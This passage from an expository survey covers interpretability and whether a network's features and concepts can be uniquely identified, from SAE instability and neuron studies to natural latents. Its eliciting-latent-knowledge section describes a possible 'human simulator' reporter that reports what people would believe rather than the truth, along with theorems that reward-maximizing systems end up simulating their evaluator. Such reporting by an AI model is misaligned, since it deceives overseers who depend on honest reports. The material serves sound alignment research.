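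Geiger and colleagues base their account of explanation on this kind of generalisation. They accept that every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task if any map is allowed. They compare this theorem to the internal model principle, which also guarantees a structure without restricting the map that reveals it. But they argue that an implementation explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do in new situations. If a network really has a general variable for "these two are the same", it should handle a pair of arrows as well as a pair of faces, provided it can recognise arrows.

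They also draw on a philosophical account that ties representation to use. On this account, part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the part can sometimes be wrong. In the grammar example, the number g carries information about gender, but the network does not use it, so g does not represent gender for choosing a verb. The account is right here, but applying it to a real network requires a separate test of use, such as the deletion experiment on addition.

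Méloux and colleagues consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but give identical predictions. Rival explanations of a network may be just as harmless if people want them only for prediction or control. However, two explanations whose predictions match on every tested input can still give different predictions for a new input or for the network after someone edits it.

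*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends that researchers state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish between. If changing a set of neurons changes the output, researchers have found a way to control the behaviour, but have not shown that those neurons are necessary or that no other set would do, so they can report "a circuit" rather than "the circuit". In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half used wording that could suggest more than the evidence supported.

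The paper also suggests that steering a model's behaviour may require only the subspace that holds a group of related concepts, but that editing one item of knowledge without disturbing the rest requires a separate coordinate for each variable.

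## Neurons, directions and sparse features as candidate coordinates

An analyst has fewer coordinate systems to choose from if the network's architecture singles out certain axes, called a privileged basis. Neurons usually provide one, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input alone. This fixes the axes up to order and scale, but it does not make them easy to interpret. Around 2023, much of the field therefore turned from neurons to large dictionaries of learned directions. These dictionaries vary between training runs, and in 2026 several groups reported that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought.

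### Why a nonlinearity singles out axes

Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, and each applies ReLU(u) = max(0, u) to its own input. If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees before the ReLU and undo the rotation afterwards, the layer computes a different function. For example, the original layer turns the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). With the rotation, (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and undoing the rotation gives (1, −1).

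An invertible change of coordinates T leaves the computation unchanged only if ReLU(Tu) = T ReLU(u) for every u, and few matrices meet this condition.

1. Set u to (1, 0) and then to (0, 1). The equation says that ReLU leaves each column of T unchanged, so T has no negative entries.
2. Set u to (1, −1). If t₁ and t₂ are the columns of T, the equation becomes ReLU(t₁ − t₂) = t₁. Wherever t₁ has a positive entry, t₂ must therefore have a zero.

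Each row of T then has exactly one positive entry, so T can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. Many recent language models use gated neurons, which multiply a nonlinear function of one input by a second input. Reversing the signs of the second input and of the neuron's output weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so the sign of such a neuron is arbitrary too.

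A purely linear channel has no such axes. Suppose one layer passes on the rolling ball's position and velocity, (p, v), and the next layer adds them using the weights (1, 1). If the first layer instead passes on ((p − v)/√2, (p + v)/√2), the next layer can use the weights (0, √2) and still get p + v. Transformers have a channel of this kind, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. They rescale the residual stream vector by its overall size before passing it to a layer, but a rotation does not change that size.

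The nonlinearity does not determine what each neuron responds to. Training could make a neuron encode the sum of the ball's velocity and the brightness of an unrelated lamp, and its axis would be as privileged as any other. Anthropic (2023) gave this as the reason neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated inputs polysemantic.

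### More features than dimensions

A neuron can be polysemantic simply because the network's features lie at an angle to the neuron axes. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", whose value the network represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored across two neurons along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features.

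Superposition is harder to undo. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. In the smallest example Shi and colleagues give, a single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two independent features, each of which is 1 with a small probability and otherwise 0. ReLU(h) estimates f₁ and ReLU(−h) estimates f₂. These estimates are wrong only when both features are present, because h is then 0, just as it is when both are absent. If each feature occurs in 1% of inputs, the estimates explain about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear estimate explains only 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network does represent.

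Three features can share a plane in a similar way if their directions are 120 degrees apart. ReLU recovers any one of them exactly when it occurs alone. But if all three occur with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with none of them.

Most theorems about recovering a world's latent variables do not cover superposition, because they assume that the representation has as many coordinates as there are latent variables. A linear map from three variables to two coordinates has no inverse, because some combination of the variables can change without changing the coordinates. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues still applies when features overlap, but it only gives a map between the last-layer representations of two networks with equal outputs. It does not identify the features in either network.

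### Sparse autoencoders and the conditions for a unique answer

Recovering features from superposition requires an assumption to make up for the missing dimensions. The usual one is sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active in any one input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on this to rewrite a vector of activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary D. It computes

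z = σ(Wh + b), ĥ = Dz + c,

where z holds the strength of each feature and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most of z at zero. Older SAEs do this with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the strengths. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

Even with a known dictionary, an activation vector may have several sparse descriptions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition that rules this out. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different descriptions with at most m features each, because subtracting one from the other would show that some set of at most 2m directions is linearly dependent. Three directions in a plane, no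 two of them parallel, have a spark of 3, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only when one feature is active at a time.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, so researchers use substitutes, such as a limit on how much any two directions overlap. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), little is understood about whether trained SAEs meet such conditions. The paper adds that the usual encoder is too simple to compute the solutions for which the practical guarantees hold.

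In practice the dictionary is unknown too. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) studies when an SAE recovers the true features, using a simplified model whose encoder and decoder share weights. In one example, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own axis, while the other two point in opposite directions along a second axis, so the activations are (0.5, 0.2). The best SAE returns the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reproduce the activations exactly, but the second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

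Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery is possible as features become so rare that two almost never occur together. The best solution is then unique up to the order of the features, provided that every pair of feature directions is at least 90 degrees apart and that the SAE has exactly as many features as the data. Nobody knows how many features a language model has. It is also doubtful that features in text so rarely occur together, since one sentence can be in French, in the past tense and about football. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an SAE trained on real activations can succeed.

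### How the random seed changes the dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time maximizing the average cosine similarity of the pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

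Two SAEs with dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Two with about 33,000 features for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs for that Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier researchers had found more than 90% agreement between L1 SAEs with small dictionaries on GPT-2.

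Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire, but its partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the mismatch to the many local optima in which training can get stuck. If they are right, a unique best solution might still exist that training does not reach, so the experiment alone does not prove that the features are unidentifiable.

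In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that some SAE features reappear across training runs much more consistently than others. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

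The unstable features fired less often than the stable ones and responded mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments. Deleting them also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than deleting stable features, even though the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to allow for their rarer firing.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. The main directions of that region in one SAE gave a good approximation of the unstable features in another. By one measure, the region covers about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable features. Two random regions of that size would also overlap considerably, so an artificial example shows the mechanism more clearly.

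In that example, Gerasimov and colleagues generated vectors of 32 numbers from 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in generic directions and the other twenty lay in one plane. Each vector was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

The spark condition helps to explain this. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition guarantees nothing once two features are active. If the eight features are drawn at random, an average of 1.6 lie in the plane, and many pairs of directions there add up to the same point. The plane can then be recovered from the data, but not the twenty directions that generated it. In earlier results on recovery by blocks, a group of variables was likewise identifiable as a whole but mixed internally. Gerasimov and colleagues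 caution that this mechanism may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

They also compared different kinds of SAE on the same layer, each with about 60 active features. A hierarchical TopK SAE has to reconstruct activations well at several levels of sparsity, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
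|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed most across runs but gave the worst reconstruction. The penalty may favour the same solution every time, whether or not that solution matches the features the network uses. About 8% of the TopK SAEs' features were still unstable even after 10 billion tokens of training.

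Stability distinguished a trained network from an untrained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed. Automatically written descriptions of the random network's features could still score well, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a network learned anything. They also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so combining several runs can give an analyst a more consistent dictionary.

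### The return to neurons

Describing a computation had seemed to take far fewer SAE features than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this comparison was unfair, because researchers had usually measured a layer's output after its final linear map. They suggest that the coordinates of that output are arbitrary, like those of the residual stream, whereas the activations before the map have a privileged basis.

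Their main test concerned whether Llama 3.1 8B follows "The parents" with "are" or "is". To test a set of neurons, they replaced all other activations of the same kind with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also did the reverse, replacing only the chosen set. Circuits made of neurons measured before each layer's final map were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the layers' outputs. With an improved method for ranking neurons by influence, about 200 neurons preserved almost the whole preference, and replacing them with their averages removed almost all of it. The SAE circuits were no smaller than the neuron circuits.

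Arora and colleagues also studied a version of Llama answering questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. These interventions are good evidence that the 23 selected neurons do what their descriptions suggest, but weaker evidence about the other 234. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

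In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence for superposition. He attributes most of the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later architectural improvements, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He argues that a neuron's uses usually develop from one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

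Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimates that roughly 90% of these halves had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs, while 2–4% remained unexplained. He calls the theory a working hypothesis and stresses that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to voyages in general.

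Cammarata and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published a more systematic study the next month. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports three kinds of measurement on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons.

- **Sparsity.** When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.
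- **Number of roles.** They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases. Most neurons had either one role or one that far outweighed the others in its effects.
- **Prediction.** AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. A second model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time in a comparison with random text.

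The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is a demanding test because a description that only listed known examples would fail it. Tigges and colleagues still found some truly polysemantic neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines how neurons affect a model's output rather than what makes them fire. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John".

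Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, a linear map that estimates which concepts a vector at an intermediate layer represents. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

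The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages over many positions in text, some of which add a lot of noise, and they describe an improved version that discards most of the noisy positions.

Neurons are also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through further training.

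### What the measurements leave open

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. With the rise in loss capped at 2.9%, the share of neurons needed on each token fell with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so a larger model can be sparser in relative terms and still leave more neurons to interpret.

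The same post reports that the figure for Goodfire's model depends on which neurons are counted. Goodfire had excluded from its test one group of neurons that are active on every token. Once the test included that group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% under a more efficient ranking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens.

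Another objection concerns the text that researchers use to interpret models. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a theory of a model should predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and proposes tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. A neuron that seems to have one function in ordinary text may have another in these tests. This matters most for safety, since the behaviour an auditor wants to anticipate may be rare in standard text datasets. The post adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results carry over to proprietary models with unpublished architectures. Such models are generally stronger than the open ones in these studies.

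The evidence supports using neurons as the first coordinates to try. They do not require training a dictionary that changes with the seed, and they introduce no reconstruction error. However, measuring how readable neurons are does not prove that the description is unique, because networks with different neurons can behave identically. Suppose a network must output a ball's speed, |v|, given its velocity v. One network could use two neurons to compute ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), while another could use one neuron and a linear path to compute 2ReLU(v) − v. Their outputs always agree, but reordering and rescaling cannot turn two neurons into one. Within one fixed network, the choice of axes is much narrower, but two analysts may still describe the same neuron differently or find different sets of neurons that control the same answer.

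The results also do not show that neurons give a complete description. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over many predictions, so the effect on a few rare ones could be large. Neurons of this kind also exist only in some of a transformer's layers. Its attention layers carry information from one word to another by taking weighted averages of vectors. Those vectors do not pass through a separate nonlinearity for each coordinate, so an analyst could still read them in any rotated set of coordinates.

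## Translating a network's variables into human concepts

Even if neurons turn out to be good coordinates, someone still has to match them to human concepts, and a match may not exist even when the network and a person make the same predictions. For example, a person may predict thermometer readings from the temperature of a gas, while a network predicts the same readings from the speeds of individual molecules. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call this problem indeterminacy and credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising it, citing his 1975 paper on theories that fit the same evidence.

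People manage to understand one another. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must rule out nearly all possible meanings before hearing the word. They look for conditions under which a variable in one model must be a function of the variables in another.

### When a translation must exist

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas. Each explains the observables with their own latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell use three conditions.

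- **Agreement on observables.** Both models give the same joint distribution of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable, so it accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy.** Someone who sees only X₁, or only X₂, can work out the latent variable.

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium very nearly satisfies both. We can estimate it precisely from either of two chunks of the gas (redundancy), and once we know it, the molecules in one chunk give us almost no further information about those in the other (mediation).

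The main theorem is that a mediator Λ determines every redundant variable R. The proof is short if there are no errors.

1. By redundancy, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. Fix a value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. These are the same variable, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant.
4. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of R, so R is a function of Λ.

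If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's latent whenever Bob's is a mediator. For example, Bob might explain the two chunks by the average energy of their molecules, and Alice's temperature is a function of that energy. If Bob's latent is natural too, each is a function of the other. The argument works only if Alice and Bob agree on the observables, because step 1 must also hold in Bob's model.

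Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once he knows it. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from either observable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem allows for small errors, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For two observables, the uncertainty about R that remains once we know Λ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. She considers every bias equally likely, and she records which side came up more often in the first batch.

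The bias is an exact mediator, because the flips are independent once we know it. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority as the first. The two majorities are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. Averaged over all cases, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The majority is not a natural latent, because the batches are still strongly related once we know it. For example, coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time will both usually have a majority of heads, but their batches look very different.

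### What the guarantee assumes

Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same two observables. Suppose two lamps turn on and off independently. Sensors 1 and 2 watch the first lamp, and sensors 3 and 4 watch the second. If Alice compares sensors 1 and 3 with sensors 2 and 4, each pair reveals the state of both lamps, so her natural latent is that joint state. If Bob compares sensors 1 and 2 with sensors 3 and 4, his two observables are independent, so a constant satisfies the conditions, and it carries no information about either lamp.

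Bob's latent must also be a mediator. If Bob is a network that predicts X₂ from X₁, a layer is a mediator if all the information passes through it and it keeps everything in X₁ that is relevant to X₂. The theorem applies to the layer as a whole, so it does not imply that any one neuron or direction holds the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expect, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that systems with limited internal bandwidth favour natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator.

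A more serious limitation is that the guaranteed function may be too complicated to find or check. The theorem allows Bob's latent to be the raw data, such as the position and velocity of every molecule or the pixels of a photograph, so the guarantee can hold even if the network makes the concept no easier to extract. Anyone who proposes a translation also has to show that it describes the network and does not compute the concept itself, which is the problem with unrestricted alignment maps. Even two natural latents match only up to an invertible map, the weakest guarantee in the first section's table. If a natural latent consists of temperature and pressure, the theorem determines the pair but does not separate them.

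Exact natural latents are also rare. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives an example in which Alice sees a random bit and Bob sees a copy of it, so they share exactly one bit. If 1% of the copies are replaced with fresh coin tosses, each observation still contains 0.955 bits of information about the other. But every combination of values is now possible, so Alice and Bob can no longer each compute an informative variable that is certain to match the other's.

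A follow-up, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), shows how the errors trade off. Imagine two cameras filming the same room. For each camera, the redundancy error is now the amount that the other camera's view would add to what we know about the latent. For any latent Λ, the two redundancy errors add up to

I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + mediation error,

where I is the information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. A latent that explains everything the cameras have in common usually contains more information than they share, and the excess cannot be read from one view alone.

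For example, two Gaussian views with a correlation of 0.8 share 0.74 bits, but the simplest variable that fully explains their relation contains 1.58 bits. This leaves an error of 0.42 bits for each view. Allowing a mediation error of 0.05 bits can reduce the error for each view to about 0.26 bits. For nearly identical views, no latent variable keeps the mediation error and both view errors below about 0.2 bits.

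These floors matter little when the views are nearly identical. If the latent explains their whole relation, the error is about half a bit for each view. This is the same as learning the bias of a die from one long run of rolls when a second, equally long run exists. Adding the second run would reduce the estimate's typical error by a factor of about 1.4, which hardly matters if the first estimate is already precise. The floors matter more for weakly related views. With a correlation of 0.5, the views share only 0.21 bits, and a latent that explains their whole relation has an error of 0.29 bits for each view.

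A latent may also be partly random, but an analyst would usually prefer a deterministic one, meaning a definite function of the data. In *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, Lorell (2026) worked with language models to produce a computer-checked proof that, for two observables with finitely many values, a deterministic latent exists whenever a partly random one does. The proof allows the total error to grow by a factor of up to 1,771. Contributors to the online discussion later cut this to 96, and the true factor may be close to 2. Even with a factor of 96, a partly random latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits, so the theorem is not yet much use for noisy data.

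Finally, the theorem is robust to errors in mediation and redundancy, but not to disagreement between the two models. Wentworth and Lorell's own *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample. Suppose a million random bits enter a channel. Alice believes the output copies the input, Bob believes it is unrelated noise, and each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

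Fifty bits is a small difference for a system of this size, but it corresponds to odds of about a quadrillion to one. A commenter objected that Alice and Bob actually live in different worlds, and that a network and a person who learned from similar experience might not differ in this way. That objection seems fair, but the example still shows that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee nearly equal concepts. Similarly, separately trained networks can have nearly equal outputs and very different representations.

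### How many labels fix a translation

People can also reduce the ambiguity by labelling examples, for instance by pairing films of the rolling ball with its measured position and velocity. The number of labels they need depends on the remaining ambiguity. The table assumes that there are d latent variables (at least two), that the labels give the value of every variable without noise, and that the examples have no special relation to each other.

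| Remaining ambiguity | Labelled examples needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering with scaling | 2 | One example fits any pairing of coordinates with variables, but a second reveals the right one |
| Rotation or reflection | d | After d − 1 examples, the sign of one direction is still open |
| Affine map | d + 1 | One example fixes the shift and d more fix the matrix |
| Any invertible map | No finite number | A map can leave all the labelled points in place and rearrange the points between them |

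Suppose a network stores a ball's velocity v and position p as −3.6v and 100p. For a ball at 2 metres moving at 1 metre per second, it stores (−3.6, 200). This one example is not enough to identify the variables, because the first number could also be the position multiplied by −1.8. For a second ball, at 3 metres and moving at 4 metres per second, it stores (−14.4, 300). The first number has quadrupled, like the velocity, and the second has grown by half, like the position. The two examples are therefore enough to match each number to its variable and find its scale, and two would also be enough for a thousand variables.

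Many identifiability theorems leave undetermined the order of the variables and a separate nonlinear rescaling of each one. No finite number of labels can determine an arbitrary rescaling exactly. But if each rescaling always rises or always falls, ranking the labelled examples by each coordinate and by each variable can reveal which coordinate matches which variable. This requires at least three examples for two variables. Each new label then narrows the range of values that a given activation could stand for.

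If the map from the network's variables to human concepts could be any invertible function, an analyst might assume that it is smooth and label examples throughout the space. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Dividing each of ten variables into ten intervals gives ten billion cells, and even a label in every cell would not determine how the map varies within a cell.

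A concept with only a few possible values is much easier to translate. If an analyst has already found a variable with k values inside the network, k − 1 labelled examples, each with a different value, are enough to name all k values. Babies may be in a similar position when they learn a word, if they have already sorted the world into kinds of things. Data sets filtered for a concept are another kind of label, and to make them people only have to select examples, not measure anything.

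Real labels contain errors, so these numbers are minimums. They also apply only if the labels describe the intended concept and the labelled examples are varied enough to distinguish it from every other candidate.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

In some cases, nobody can provide such varied examples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people's judgments of the predicted videos determine which sequence it carries out. Some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or would tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must somehow keep track of the swap or the tampering, even though the video looks fine.

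Suppose the developers add a reporter, a small network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each location, this reporter checks where the diamond is.
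- **The human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from watching it.

In simple cases people reach the right conclusion, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same training loss. If a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it can copy them and so fit the labels better than the direct translator does.

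This can happen even if the translation is linear. Let t be 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 if not, and let s be 1 if it appears to be there and 0 if not. Suppose the activations encode each variable along its own direction. In every labelled case t = s, so a probe for t, a probe for s and any weighted average of the two all fit the labels perfectly. More labels of the same kind do not help, because all the labelled points lie on the line t = s. A single reliable label for a case where t and s differ would decide between the two probes, but those are the cases in which people are fooled.

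Natural latents do not solve this problem either. If a thief can fool every camera, no one can tell from any camera's film whether the diamond is there. A commenter in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* made the general point that people often care about things that typical sensor readings do not determine.

Christiano and colleagues first looked for training data that would separate the two reporters. A person could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the result, knowing things that a viewer would miss. A simulator could still give the right label using only human concepts if it reasoned more carefully than any viewer. It would fail later if the system exploited a physical effect that no human understands. AI assistants might teach people about such effects, but this could take far more computation than training the predictor. People could instead adopt the best predictive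 model that a computer search can find. But that model might have no variable for the diamond, in which case people could use it to label only the observations.

They also considered penalties and rewards that might make training prefer the honest reporter when both fit the data. The idea of rewarding varied answers comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest for solutions. ("ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge".)

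| Training favours reporters that | Why this might help | How a dishonest reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| are simple | The simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning | That model has a fixed size, while the translation grows with the predictor |
| compute little | The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached | The training questions may need little reasoning |
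| rely on early steps of the prediction | The simulator needs the finished video | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the thief will steal the diamond |
| work with only one predictor | A translation fits one predictor, while the simulator needs only a video | The simulator can check for the expected predictor and answer nonsense for any other |
| give varied answers | The truth can differ between cases that look the same | The simulator can use the predictor's state as a random number to choose among answers a person would find possible |

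These counterexamples show only what could happen. Christiano and colleagues rejected any method if they could conceive of a case where it fails, because they wanted one that would still work for systems far more capable than people. They thought it plausible that simple training would produce the honest reporter in practice. They also thought it was worth pursuing penalties on computation combined with checks for consistency across many inputs.

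Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. The evaluator, which may be a person, rewards answers it believes are correct. According to one theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that earns as much reward as possible in all circumstances simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly.

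The other theorem covers evaluators that make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. For example, engineers might label simple programs perfectly but miss subtle bugs in harder ones. If the training method is not biased toward any of the systems that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts the engineers' verdicts. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

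Both theorems assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables and use the same names for them. The problem would therefore remain even if every neuron stood for a familiar concept. But the impossibility result covers only training methods that use feedback on behaviour and don't favour some solutions over others. Real training does favour some solutions, and developers can also base feedback on a network's activations. Friedl and colleagues list this use of interpretability as future work and do not propose a solution.

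### Looking for truth without labels

If labels cannot separate truth from what people believe, a property that only truth has might do so. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Researchers turn each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". They then train a linear probe on the model's activations, without telling it which answer is right. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two texts, training minimises

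(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages answers near 50%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this condition does not single out truth. Any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, gives zero loss when p⁺ is that number and p⁻ is 1 minus it, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0. For 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the answers, and all of them give zero loss. A second theorem shows that for any probe, even an imperfect one, and any chosen set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

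Not all of these probes are possible in practice, since a linear probe can only use directions that exist in the activations. Like the 2019 impossibility theorem for disentanglement, the result does not show which solution training will find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They compared contrast-consistent search with two standard methods that also need no labels, clustering and principal component analysis.

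In one experiment, the methods had to discover whether film reviews were positive or negative, and they did this well with ordinary prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. The standard methods now mostly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Many runs of contrast-consistent search did the same, some with 100% accuracy.

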